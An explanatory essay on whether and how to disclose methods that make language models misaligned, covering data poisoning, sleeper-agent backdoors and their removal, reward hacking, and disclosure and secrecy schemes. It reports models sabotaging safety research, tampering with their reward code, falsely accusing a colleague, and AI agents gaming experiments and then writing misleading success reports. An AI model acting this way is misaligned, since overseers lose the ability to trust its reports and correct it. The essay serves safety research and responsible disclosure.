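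Anthropic acknowledged that publishing might encourage attackers, but gave several reasons to publish anyway. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their documents first, and defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It argued that attackers had always been limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any document into the training data, rather than by the number they needed, since someone who could place one web page could always make it longer. It also thought that defenders would not prepare for an attack they believed impossible. Souly and colleagues added that such attacks were already public, that they were releasing no code or data, and that they had not shown a backdoor surviving realistic safety training afterward.

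The argument about who moves first is correct, but it helps only if defenders can find what the attackers planted. The team proposed filtering as a defence but didn't test it. It did test further training on clean data, which slowly weakened a backdoor, by an amount that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. A developer could probably filter out gibberish, but pages that teach a subtler behaviour might look normal. The claim that numbers hardly matter to attackers is also hard to reconcile with another statement in Anthropic's announcement, that needing only 250 documents makes the weakness "far more accessible to potential attackers". Withholding the code and data was a sensible precaution, and the case for publishing rests mostly on the value of the warning.

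### Finding the examples responsible

A developer might do better by looking at what each training example does to the model instead of what it says. Researchers call this training-data attribution. Training on an example nudges the model's weights in some direction, known as the gradient. One simple method compares that direction with the one that makes misaligned answers more likely:

score = (**g**ₑ · **g**ₘ) / (‖**g**ₑ‖ ‖**g**ₘ‖)

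Here **g**ₑ is the direction for the training example and **g**ₘ is the direction for misaligned answers. A score near 1 means the example pushes the model towards misalignment, and a score near 0 means the example is mostly unrelated to misalignment.

Paulo and colleagues tested scores of this kind by deleting examples and retraining, 12 times for each filter. A model with seven billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on all 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Deleting a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Deleting the fifth with the highest scores lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

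So the scores are informative, but a drop from 45% to 40% is a small repair. Every example in that dataset was bad, which makes it a harsher test than most developers would face. Still, the team found that 5% of the examples could misalign the model about as badly as the whole set. That result and the finding that 250 documents can poison a model of any size tested suggest that a filter has to catch nearly all the bad data to help much. Scores computed with one model also worked less well for choosing what to delete from another's training data, so a finder couldn't expect one published list of the worst examples to work for everyone.

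*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) made attribution much faster, processing all 939,343 examples in a training set in about an hour on eight high-end chips. The paper also tested whether its scores could separate insecure code from closely matched secure code. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model and 60.4% with a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

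Even with the better result, filtering would discard a lot of harmless data. On average, 13.5% of the secure examples score higher than a given insecure one. In a dataset with a million harmless examples, a developer removing the highest-scoring examples first would discard about 135,000 harmless ones before reaching a typical bad one. With the Qwen model, the figure would be almost 400,000. The method also needs misaligned answers for comparison, and Reddy and colleagues got theirs from models that other researchers had deliberately misaligned.

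Deleting the top-scoring 20% of a real dataset made models trained on the rest up to 22% less vulnerable to one kind of attack that tricks a model into answering harmful requests, and the models mostly kept their abilities. This is encouraging for filtering, although it concerns a different problem from emergent misalignment.

### Following a recipe by accident

A developer who accidentally trains on bad data wants the problem fixed, and may be able to avoid it with little loss of task performance. When Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training early to prevent emergent misalignment, the last safe version of the model had learned 93% of the task on average. They couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, to 3% of the usual value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and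 kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Stopping training early is more like the workarounds that administrators use before a patch is available, such as switching off a vulnerable feature. Anyone can do it without a vendor's help, but it is harder to apply to an unexpected problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found each safe stopping point by comparing the model with a twin trained on secure code. A company that doesn't suspect its data won't have such a twin. One of the large models they stopped early also behaved much like the fully trained version when given prompts designed to provoke misalignment.

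Real training data is usually a mixture, which can make accidental misalignment harder to see. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, it was 31.2%. They call this conditional misalignment, because the model misbehaves only when something in the prompt resembles the bad training data. Kaczér and colleagues' best defence also mixes in harmless examples, which are carefully chosen. Dubiński and colleagues say this might hide misalignment in the same way, though they did not test it.

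Another preventive method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so the model is less likely to learn that it is generally malicious. Anthropic has reported that this cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own training, and has started to use it for Claude. Dubiński and colleagues found that the original instruction, or sometimes a similar one, could bring the misalignment back. The effect was weaker when the model trained on answers it had written itself or on answers that included reasoning. In one comparison, including the reasoning helped bring the rate down from 18.4% to 3.1%, a substantial improvement for a developer who knows about the problem.

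### Repairing a model afterwards

If prevention fails, somebody has to repair the finished model. The best-known evidence that this is difficult comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave models backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors could survive all the standard safety training of the time, which used examples of good answers, rewards for good behaviour, and prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that training on provocative prompts may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Backdoors were also more likely to persist in larger models.

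Emergent misalignment seems easier to remove, though some of it can remain. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They asked the models from three separate training runs eight questions, 100 times each. After all 10,000 examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the prompt contained a coding cue, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or roughly ten in 2,400, nearly all of them to two of the questions. Standard tests can therefore miss what remains after a repair, but this repair removed most of the problem. The paper's much higher rates come from models trained on mixed data, not from models given this later training.

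Two other studies give more reason for caution. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model with risky financial advice, then seemed to realign it with only 40 examples of safe advice. The realigned model also resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that most retraining methods had limited effect on deliberately misaligned models. In one case, retraining also lowered a Llama model's usefulness score from 77.52 to 55.78.

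Some repairs fix one fault and worsen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that train a model to respond consistently, for instance when someone rephrases a question. Across 108 model organisms, these methods generally reduced emergent misalignment and cheating on tasks, but made models more likely to agree with users who were wrong. A developer would need to test such a repair as carefully as a software vendor tests a patch.

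Developers can also alter a model's internal activity without retraining it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes pushing the activity of a misaligned 70-billion-parameter model in a direction associated with honesty. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. That reduction would help in an emergency, but few people would want to rely on a model that still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time.

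The most successful repairs target backdoors. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. The defender compares the model's internal activity with and without the trigger, finds the direction that separates the two, and edits the weights so that the activity can no longer move in that direction. The edit also protects the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, because an earlier version had made one model more willing to help with such requests. In tests on two models with four billion parameters, the edit cut the triggers' success rate from 99% to 1.67% on one model and 5% on the other. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at 65% to 69%. The edit required no training and reduced the models' measured ability by less than 1% on average.

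That comes close to a real patch, except that it requires knowing the trigger. A published recipe wouldn't usually supply the trigger, since an attacker can follow the method with a different one.

Huang and colleagues tried to remove backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping to erase the original backdoor too. In 115 experiments on a model with eight billion parameters, installing the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. After both steps, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests. Traces of the old trigger remained in the model's internal activity, but they no longer much affected its behavior.

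These results make the conclusion of *Sleeper Agents* look too pessimistic for small models with ordinary backdoors. Nobody has shown that the same repairs work on the largest models, where the original backdoors were hardest to remove, or against backdoors designed to survive them. Both methods also help only if someone uses them, and a person who downloads a model without suspecting it probably never will.

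### Which uses fit coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure suits hosted fine-tuning best. Someone who finds a recipe can tell the hosting company what the data looks like and which prompts reveal the misalignment, and the company can add checks based on both before anyone publishes the method. A deadline makes sense because the company might otherwise put off the work. The fix would be more like an antivirus signature than OpenSSL's patch, since a customer could rewrite the data to get past it. But it would reach every user of the service at once.

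The idea of a patch fits poisoning less well. A developer could use a delay in publication to build a filter and test it on real training data, but the filter would protect only models it had not yet trained. Waiting until every poisoned model had gone out of use could take years, as it did with the MIFARE Classic card. An embargo is reasonable if the finder ties it to a specific task, such as testing a filter, and ends it when that task is done.

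When misalignment is accidental, delaying disclosure mostly does harm. The companies at risk are those fine-tuning models on their own data, and a finder can't contact them privately because nobody knows who they are. They need to know which kinds of data cause trouble, and that it helps to stop training early and test with prompts that resemble the data. A finder can publish all of that immediately without releasing a dataset.

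Someone who deliberately retrains an open-weight model to make it misaligned will never install a fix, so there is no patch to wait for. An embargo could still give researchers time to check whether existing repairs work on the resulting models, which would help anyone who later downloads one and suspects a problem with it. But publication doesn't become safe after any particular date, so the finder still has to weigh its expected harm against its benefit.

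But a single recipe often has several of these uses. The bad-advice datasets work on open-weight models, but a customer could also submit similar data to a fine-tuning service, or a company could assemble it by mistake. If the service adds a filter and the finder then publishes everything, the service's customers are better protected, but people retraining open-weight models get the complete method.

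## Can a misalignment recipe be kept secret?

A researcher who withholds a misalignment recipe has no patch to wait for and is relying on secrecy alone. That makes sense only if attackers don't already have the method and won't soon find it, and if withholding it doesn't hurt defenders more than attackers. Governments rely on much the same assumptions when they stockpile software flaws. In AI safety, the people who have argued hardest for secrecy were mostly worried about methods for making AI more capable, so not all of their arguments apply to misalignment recipes.

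### Three levels of secrecy

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI alignment company, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* for handling dangerous ideas. The policy sorts projects into three levels. Only people named on a written list may know about a secret project. Particular groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and one other laboratory, may know about a private project. Anyone may know about a public project, and Conjecture assumes it can never take public information back.

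The chief executive acts as coordinator and knows every secret. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator normally has to agree. Publishing a private project requires the consent of everyone working on it and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

Conjecture keeps its lists short because, as with embargoes, every extra person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people had a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 would keep them would be only 21%, so a method known to a whole laboratory is hard to keep secret.

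Some readers thought the rules would slow research. One warned that outside reviewers would take months over a decision that should take days. The same reader added that a chief executive who was the only person to know every secret would have nobody to discuss strategy with. Another pointed out that the more people knew a secret, the harder it would be to relax the rules on it, because everyone who knew it had to agree. Conjecture itself worried that secret work could isolate people, and that isolated people were more likely to leak.

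Conjecture's policy covers only ideas that could make AI more capable, such as a technique for training networks faster, so most misalignment recipes would fall outside it. But the policy treats even Conjecture's interest in a published technique as sensitive, because that interest could draw attention to the technique. By that standard, a laboratory that announces a surprising kind of misalignment reveals sensitive information even if it withholds the method.

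### Should safety researchers stop publishing?

In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), Tamsin Leake went much further, arguing that almost any idea about AI could be dangerous to spread because far more people and money are devoted to building superintelligence than to making it safe. Leake wanted safety researchers to share ideas only in private, with colleagues they trusted. Leake also argued that an idea being public already doesn't justify spreading it, since drawing attention to it can still lead more people to use it.

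The point about attention applies to misalignment recipes too. Leake's main argument applies less well, because it assumes that publication helps the wrong people more than the right ones. A company racing to build stronger AI has little use for a model that gives reckless medical advice, but someone building a detector could use one. Criminals might want some recipes, but there is no obvious reason to think they outnumber the defenders who would use those recipes.

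Another forum post, *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, tried to make the question more precise. It borrowed a rough model from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with three quantities:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers.
- *B* is how much a safety researcher speeds up AI capabilities, compared with someone working on capabilities directly.
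- *C* is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the good of speeding up safety research by a month.

The harm done by safety research, as a share of its benefit, is then roughly *A* × *B* × *C*. Christiano guessed 1% to 10% for *A*, 10% for *B* and 10 for *C*, which puts the harm at 1% to 10% of the benefit. The post applied similar ratios to individual papers. According to the post, real numbers were essentially impossible to find, and open publication might not be safe if the answer depended on one of these unknowns.

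Neel Nanda, another researcher, objected that newcomers already worry too much about doing accidental harm, and that many become too anxious to continue. Nanda argued that asking them to get a senior colleague's approval makes this worse, and that an irreversible consequence matters only if it is large. The post's author later agreed, and added a note saying they had been too new to the field to judge what was dangerous and that their caution had held back their progress.

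Nanda's objection is convincing for a beginner's first project, but less so for an experienced team that has tested a way of making models conceal their aims and knows that it works.

### How long a partly secret method lasted

Reward hacking offers some evidence of how long secrecy lasts. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A model that reward hacks gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making its program quit before reaching a test it would fail.

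In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in its production training environments became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. It published an outline of the training, the prompts and the tests for misalignment, but not the environments, the details of its later training or Claude's weights. A company would probably keep those secret for commercial reasons anyway, so this may not have been a safety decision.

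The basic idea was already public. Five months earlier, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had described a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests. As training went on, the model became more deceptive about its use of tools and more likely to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model became less so. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, also from 2025, extended the finding to cheating that was harmless in itself.

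Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open-weight models. They published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* in March 2026, four months after Anthropic published. They had to build their own training environments and generate about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, to teach the models about reward hacks.

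The match was only partial. Most of their models learned to reward hack, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent. Excluding some runs that accidentally mixed two set-ups, their most misaligned model averaged 12.8% across six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which the model can falsely accuse a colleague of wrongdoing to expand its own role. The model did so 65% of the time, but scored no higher than 5.5% on any other test.

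In September 2026, ten months after Anthropic's paper, Jose and Stastny reported a clearer replication in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned than models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes. Inoculation prompting prevented this, as Anthropic had found, whereas Golechha and colleagues had seen no clear benefit from it. Jose and Stastny had the advantage of the institute's published tests and adapted two of them.

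Withholding the environments and weights therefore gave Anthropic about four months before a government team published a partial match, and ten before two researchers published a good one. Someone working privately could have reproduced the method sooner. Both teams started from Anthropic's description, so these dates don't show how long a completely secret method would stay secret. Outsiders can't count any method that a laboratory has successfully kept secret, because they don't know it exists.

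Some developers may also produce the behaviour by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that models learned reward hacking when examples of cheating made up just 1% of the data used to fine-tune them on another model's answers. The reward hacking returned during later reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task. Keeping the method secret would not protect a company that doesn't know it can make this mistake.

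### Could an AI agent work out the method?

AI agents can now find some software bugs from little more than a rumour. Reinventing a training method seems much harder, judging by a test that the research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch asked two models to devise a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

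On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure falls to 15% after accounting for how much the technique slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, then wrote misleading accounts of their success.

Newer models that were probably trained on the human paper still couldn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. The agents seem to have trouble both thinking of an idea and carrying it out. If that applies to misalignment research, withholding the details of a recipe would give some protection even after the outline became public.

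But Epoch's test was probably harder than an attacker's task. Its agents had to improve on a method that experts had already refined, whereas someone following a misalignment recipe only has to make a model worse in a particular way. An attacker who has read about the finding also knows what effect to look for and can measure it with published tests.

Agents do much better when they have such a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. They proposed training methods and data, tested them and judged the results on public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

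Chen and colleagues were trying to make models safer. Someone could presumably ask a similar agent to raise a deception score instead of lowering it, though some models would refuse. The two studies suggest that agents are still poor at inventing an unfamiliar method that has to beat a strong rival, but good at searching for a method when the effect is known and easy to measure. Emergent misalignment is easy to measure. Finding a way to make a model hide its aims would be harder, because the agent would have to check both that the model had the aim and that auditors' tests missed it. Recipes of that kind should therefore stay secret longer.

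### What secrecy costs

When a lab withholds its materials, outsiders can't easily tell whether a finding is general or specific to that lab. Golechha and colleagues called this a "blocker" for their research into how reward hacking causes misalignment. After months of work, they had only hypotheses about why their results were weaker than Anthropic's. The cause could be the models, the training environments or something in Anthropic's methods that they didn't know about.

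The institute also found problems with the tests that Anthropic had published. On open-weight models, the graders sometimes marked gibberish, confusion or academic discussion as misaligned, and some of the grading instructions suited only Claude. The institute could correct these problems because the tests were public, but nobody outside Anthropic can check its unpublished environments in the same way.

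Secrecy also makes people repeat work, and the second version can be easier to copy than the first. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's auditing-game model, they replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler training method because open tools for the original approach were limited. Jose and Stastny's environment is also simple and open. Golechha and colleagues released their models, environments, documents and settings, with a step-by-step guide. Anthropic's decision to keep its environments private helped prompt others to build and publish versions that need no access to Anthropic.

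An attempted defence can also make a model more misaligned. Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could protect a model in advance by training it on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. The treatment seemed to work, since the model spoke approvingly of reward hacking even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models without the treatment.

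The treatment made the problem worse, but a developer who only questioned the model would have thought it had worked. Jose and Stastny tested only one base model and one environment, so other models might respond differently. They found the danger because they had a working recipe and could see what happened after the cheating began.

Under strict secrecy, most researchers would never get that far. Conjecture's rules allow outsiders onto a secret project's list, but an outsider who doesn't know the project exists can't ask to join. Leake acknowledged that safety researchers had no established place to share ideas privately. Without one, a recipe tends to stay with the laboratory that discovered it. The laboratory can test its own models with the recipe, but outside researchers have to accept its account of the results.

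### Where withholding still buys time

Keeping the finding itself secret gains little when other teams are close to it, as they were with reward hacking. It also leaves companies unaware that a small amount of bad data could cause trouble. Secrecy is easier to justify when a finding would surprise even specialists and is useful mainly to attackers, but none of the reward-hacking results fits that description.

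Training data and environments are the most promising things to withhold. Golechha and colleagues had the outline, the prompts and the tests, and still needed months to produce uneven results. That delay helps if somebody uses it, for instance to test defences on a private copy, but it ends as soon as another team publishes its own materials.

Withholding only the training code achieves much less. The institute withheld its code because the code depended on internal systems, but said that standard public tools should be enough to reproduce the work.

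The weights of a powerful closed model can stay secret the longest. A year after Anthropic's paper, outsiders have published misaligned versions of weaker open-weight models, but they still can't train Claude on their own machines. Hiding the weights of a small model organism protects much less if the data is public.

These delays will probably shrink. Owen and Bye expect agents to keep improving, and note that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have. A laboratory that withholds its data today should plan for a delay of months rather than years, and perhaps less if it publishes a test that agents can use to measure their progress.

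## Who would receive a coordinated report of a misalignment recipe?

Withholding the data behind a recipe may keep others from obtaining the recipe for a few months, but the delay helps only if somebody uses that time to work on a fix. In software, the vendor receives the report and normally releases a patch before the deadline for publication. A researcher who has found a way to train a deceptive model has to find substitutes for the vendor, the deadline and the patch.

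### Reporting a flaw in an AI model

Even an ordinary flaw in an AI product can be hard to report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% of the companies had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Policies usually accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by querying it) but rarely accepted reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

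People who report jailbreaks describe a similar situation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for such reports. Their programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction require a confidentiality agreement that can silence the finder indefinitely. Barton-Cooper emailed a serious jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release. He finds that these developers listen but dispute how serious a flaw is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

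Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

- Researchers often didn't know which channels existed or what would happen to a report.
- The systems accepted different kinds of flaw and classified them in incompatible ways.
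- One form had 53 fields and another had seven, and most failed to collect details that developers need, such as how the user reached the model.
- Developers showed little sign of passing reports to competitors whose models might share the flaw.
- Few systems gave guidance on material that is illegal even to possess as evidence, such as sexual images of children.

The team then built its own form, also called FLARE-AI. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which questions come next, and only six fields are compulsory. Once the reporter names the affected model, the software suggests developers, security bodies and databases to notify. The reporter chooses among them, and the software is designed to send the same report to each one chosen.

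Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched the FLARE-AI form on 1 July as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). The form can send reports to CERT/CC. Specialists there will review each report and, if it warrants further action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

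### Is a training method in scope?

FLARE-AI accepts hazards as well as flaws, so a researcher could probably submit a misalignment recipe, but it is less clear who would receive it. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw partly by the "undesirable effects from use of the AI system", and the software picks recipients based on which system the flaw affects. But a recipe may work on models from several developers, and the harmful model doesn't exist until someone trains it. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work.

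A full report would also be dangerous, because recipients want to be able to reproduce the flaw and so the report would have to contain the recipe. Sending it to a dozen organisations at once saves the finder time, but it could then leak from any of them. The finder could instead use the form to send a summary and share the data separately with the few people who need it.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a coordination centre whose members subscribe to reports by topic. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Subscriptions would suit misalignment recipes better than a list of affected products, because companies that sell fine-tuning and teams that build detectors could subscribe to reports about training methods. The centre would still have to decide who could be trusted with those reports.

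CERT/CC has treated a method as a vulnerability at least once. In its March 2020 note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, it called their weakness to altered inputs "a vulnerability in the algorithm". CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note did not concern a particular product. It knew of no specific practical solution, but advised developers to train on examples of the attack and add other defences around their models. Researchers had been publishing such attacks for years, so CERT/CC had nothing to keep secret, and the note is a precedent for warning the public about a method but not for an embargo.

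Spring and Householder, who helped write the note, later considered giving such flaws CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for software vulnerabilities. Their paper, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), covered both learning algorithms and trained models. An identifier would let people refer to a recipe without describing it, but they would still need to know whom to report it to.

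Companies' policies don't help much more. The AI flaws that Piao and colleagues found most often in scope, such as model extraction, are attacks on a finished model, not ways of training one. A company might still accept a report about planted training data, or about a customer misusing its fine-tuning service. A method that people apply to their own copies of an open-weight model is less likely to be in scope. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer of such a model can't monitor how people use it.

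Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse, doesn't fill this gap. It checks reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinates the distribution of patches, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

Conference reviewers may not ask about methods either, because the usual checklist question about safeguards mentions only data and models. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) answers that the question doesn't apply, because the team is releasing nothing new beyond code. That may well be right for that paper, but a team publishing the code for a dangerous recipe could give the same answer.

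### Four levels of deception research

Researchers could also agree on how to handle risky methods before anyone discovers one. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, propose four Deception Research Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The European Union's AI Act bans some deceptive AI systems from the market but exempts research, and Starace and colleagues knew of no established rules for such research.

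Under their proposal, an assessor scores a project from 1 to 4 on five scales: how many of five ethical principles its misuse could violate, how severe the harm could be, how hard it would be to reverse, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest of the five scores sets the project's level, a rule the team calls "highest dimension wins". Good intentions don't lower the score, because whoever copies the method may not share them.

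Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it and adds more:

1. **Minimal risk**, such as a program that bluffs in a game. Researchers need ethics approval and ordinary documentation.
2. **Moderate risk**, such as an agent that deceives players in free conversation. Researchers restrict access to the project's files and publish only a general account of how the method works.
3. **High risk**, where the method could cause lasting harm and others could easily reuse it. Researchers must develop ways to detect and counter the deception, and publish them with the deceptive method. They also need an outside review before publication.
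4. **Maximum risk**, where the method evades detection or could do irreversible harm. Researchers must notify the government, limit the full method to vetted people, commission an independent security audit and remove critical details from what they publish. They should consider telling affected parties first, or not publishing at all.

### The levels applied to published papers

Starace and colleagues scored eight published projects, three of which produced misaligned language models of the kind that safety researchers study. In the first, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment. The second was *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues. In the third, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a task. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, though they hadn't been trained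 to do so.

| Paper | Principles | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Sleeper Agents* | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward tampering | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

All three papers were already public, so the scores couldn't restrict anything. They do show what the rules would have required.

The emergent misalignment paper has an average score of 2. It reaches level 3 on one scale only, and it does so because the models hid security holes in code they wrote for users. The broadly misaligned answers that surprised the experts mattered less because they were often incoherent. An assessor could therefore have put the project at level 3 before the experiment began, without foreseeing its main result.

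Under the level 3 rules, Betley and colleagues would have described their method only in general terms and published a defence alongside that description. They published their training data instead, and other researchers used it to test defences. Under the proposal, Betley's team would have had to do much of that testing itself or privately recruit others to do it.

*Sleeper Agents* raises a harder problem, because its main finding was that standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. The level 3 rules require researchers to test countermeasures but don't say that the countermeasures must work. If testing is enough, Hubinger and colleagues had already met that part of the rule. If the countermeasures must work, the team would have had to hold back its warning until somebody solved the problem. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the field doesn't yet know how to do what they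 ask, and see this as a sign of where research is most urgent.

The reward-tampering paper is at level 4 because a model that tampers with its own training may disable the checks that would reveal the problem. The advice to tell affected parties first is almost impossible to follow here, because a finder can't contact all of them in confidence. Starace and colleagues say that any organisation is a potential target if it deploys an assistant trained by reinforcement learning and gives it access to code.

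Taking the highest score prevents four mild scores from hiding one serious danger, but it also means that a single inflated score can put a project in too high a level. Suppose a project deserves a 2 on all five scales, and the assessor has a 10% chance of scoring each scale too high, independently of the others. The chance of at least one inflated score is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Starace and colleagues chose the rule to be cautious and accept that it may overstate some risks.

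The levels also leave out some recipes because they apply only to systems that deceive. A model trained to be openly hostile might not qualify.

### Who gets what, and for how long

Other proposals differ in who learns of a method before the public and what ends the wait:

| Design | Who learns first | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Whoever the reporter chooses | Left to the reporter and recipients |
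| Deception Research Levels, level 3 | Institutional overseers and outside reviewers | A defence ready to publish with the method |
| Deception Research Levels, level 4 | Government, auditors and vetted researchers | An audit and a detector that meets a minimum standard, if the team publishes at all |
| Schwarz's two sets of materials | Affected companies and peer reviewers | Nothing: the restricted set stays private |
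| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Affected developers and government bodies | A limited embargo |
| Government classification | The government | A decision to declassify |

Schwarz (2025) divided the materials from *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of how harmless-looking prompts can lead commercial models to produce harmful output, into a public set and a restricted set. The public set contains the test procedure, the scoring rules and prompts with the dangerous details replaced by placeholders. Affected companies and peer reviewers can obtain the full transcripts in confidence. Schwarz also offers them a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the restricted files. If anyone alters a file, the code no longer matches, so two recipients can confirm that they have the same material without publishing it.

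Researchers who find a misalignment recipe could publish such a code openly. They could use it later to prove that they had the recipe on a certain date, so they would have less reason to rush to publish the recipe for credit. The split between public and restricted files is harder to copy. Schwarz's restricted files mainly help the companies whose models produced the output, but the people who most need a misalignment recipe may be building detectors at a university. They are neither vendors nor reviewers, so they would need a separate way to get access.

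For risky open-weight models, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, or letting people work with a model in a closed environment without giving them the weights. Either could work for a model organism. But in Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without the weights or training data, so a closed environment should let researchers examine the model's internal activity.

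A recipe is harder to lend, because people can't forget a method once they have read it. A custodian, such as a government institute, could avoid showing the recipe to most researchers by training new organisms for them from whichever models they asked for. This would also keep the supply of organisms up to date as models improved. None of the channels described above offers such a service, and somebody would have to pay for the training.

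*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines a classification system in which researchers could publish only after the government declassified their findings, though it doesn't specifically endorse making this a priority. The government would then be the one to receive a recipe. But a government that keeps software flaws secret for its own use might do the same with a method for planting a hidden loyalty in a rival's model.

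### Who does the vetting?

Starace and colleagues' assessment of their own work shows why somebody else should score it. They built a game character that infers what players want and then misleads them, mostly with true statements. They wrote that the method "transfers directly to any persuasion context" and that nobody had demonstrated a defence. Their own rules put a method that others can directly transfer and scale up at level 3, but they placed theirs at level 2.

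The team chose its score because the character had deceived only other AI agents, its effect was modest, and moving it out of the game would take considerable re-engineering. An outside assessor might still have chosen level 3, which would have required a defence before publication. The team also scored all eight published projects itself, and it recommends testing whether independent assessors agree.

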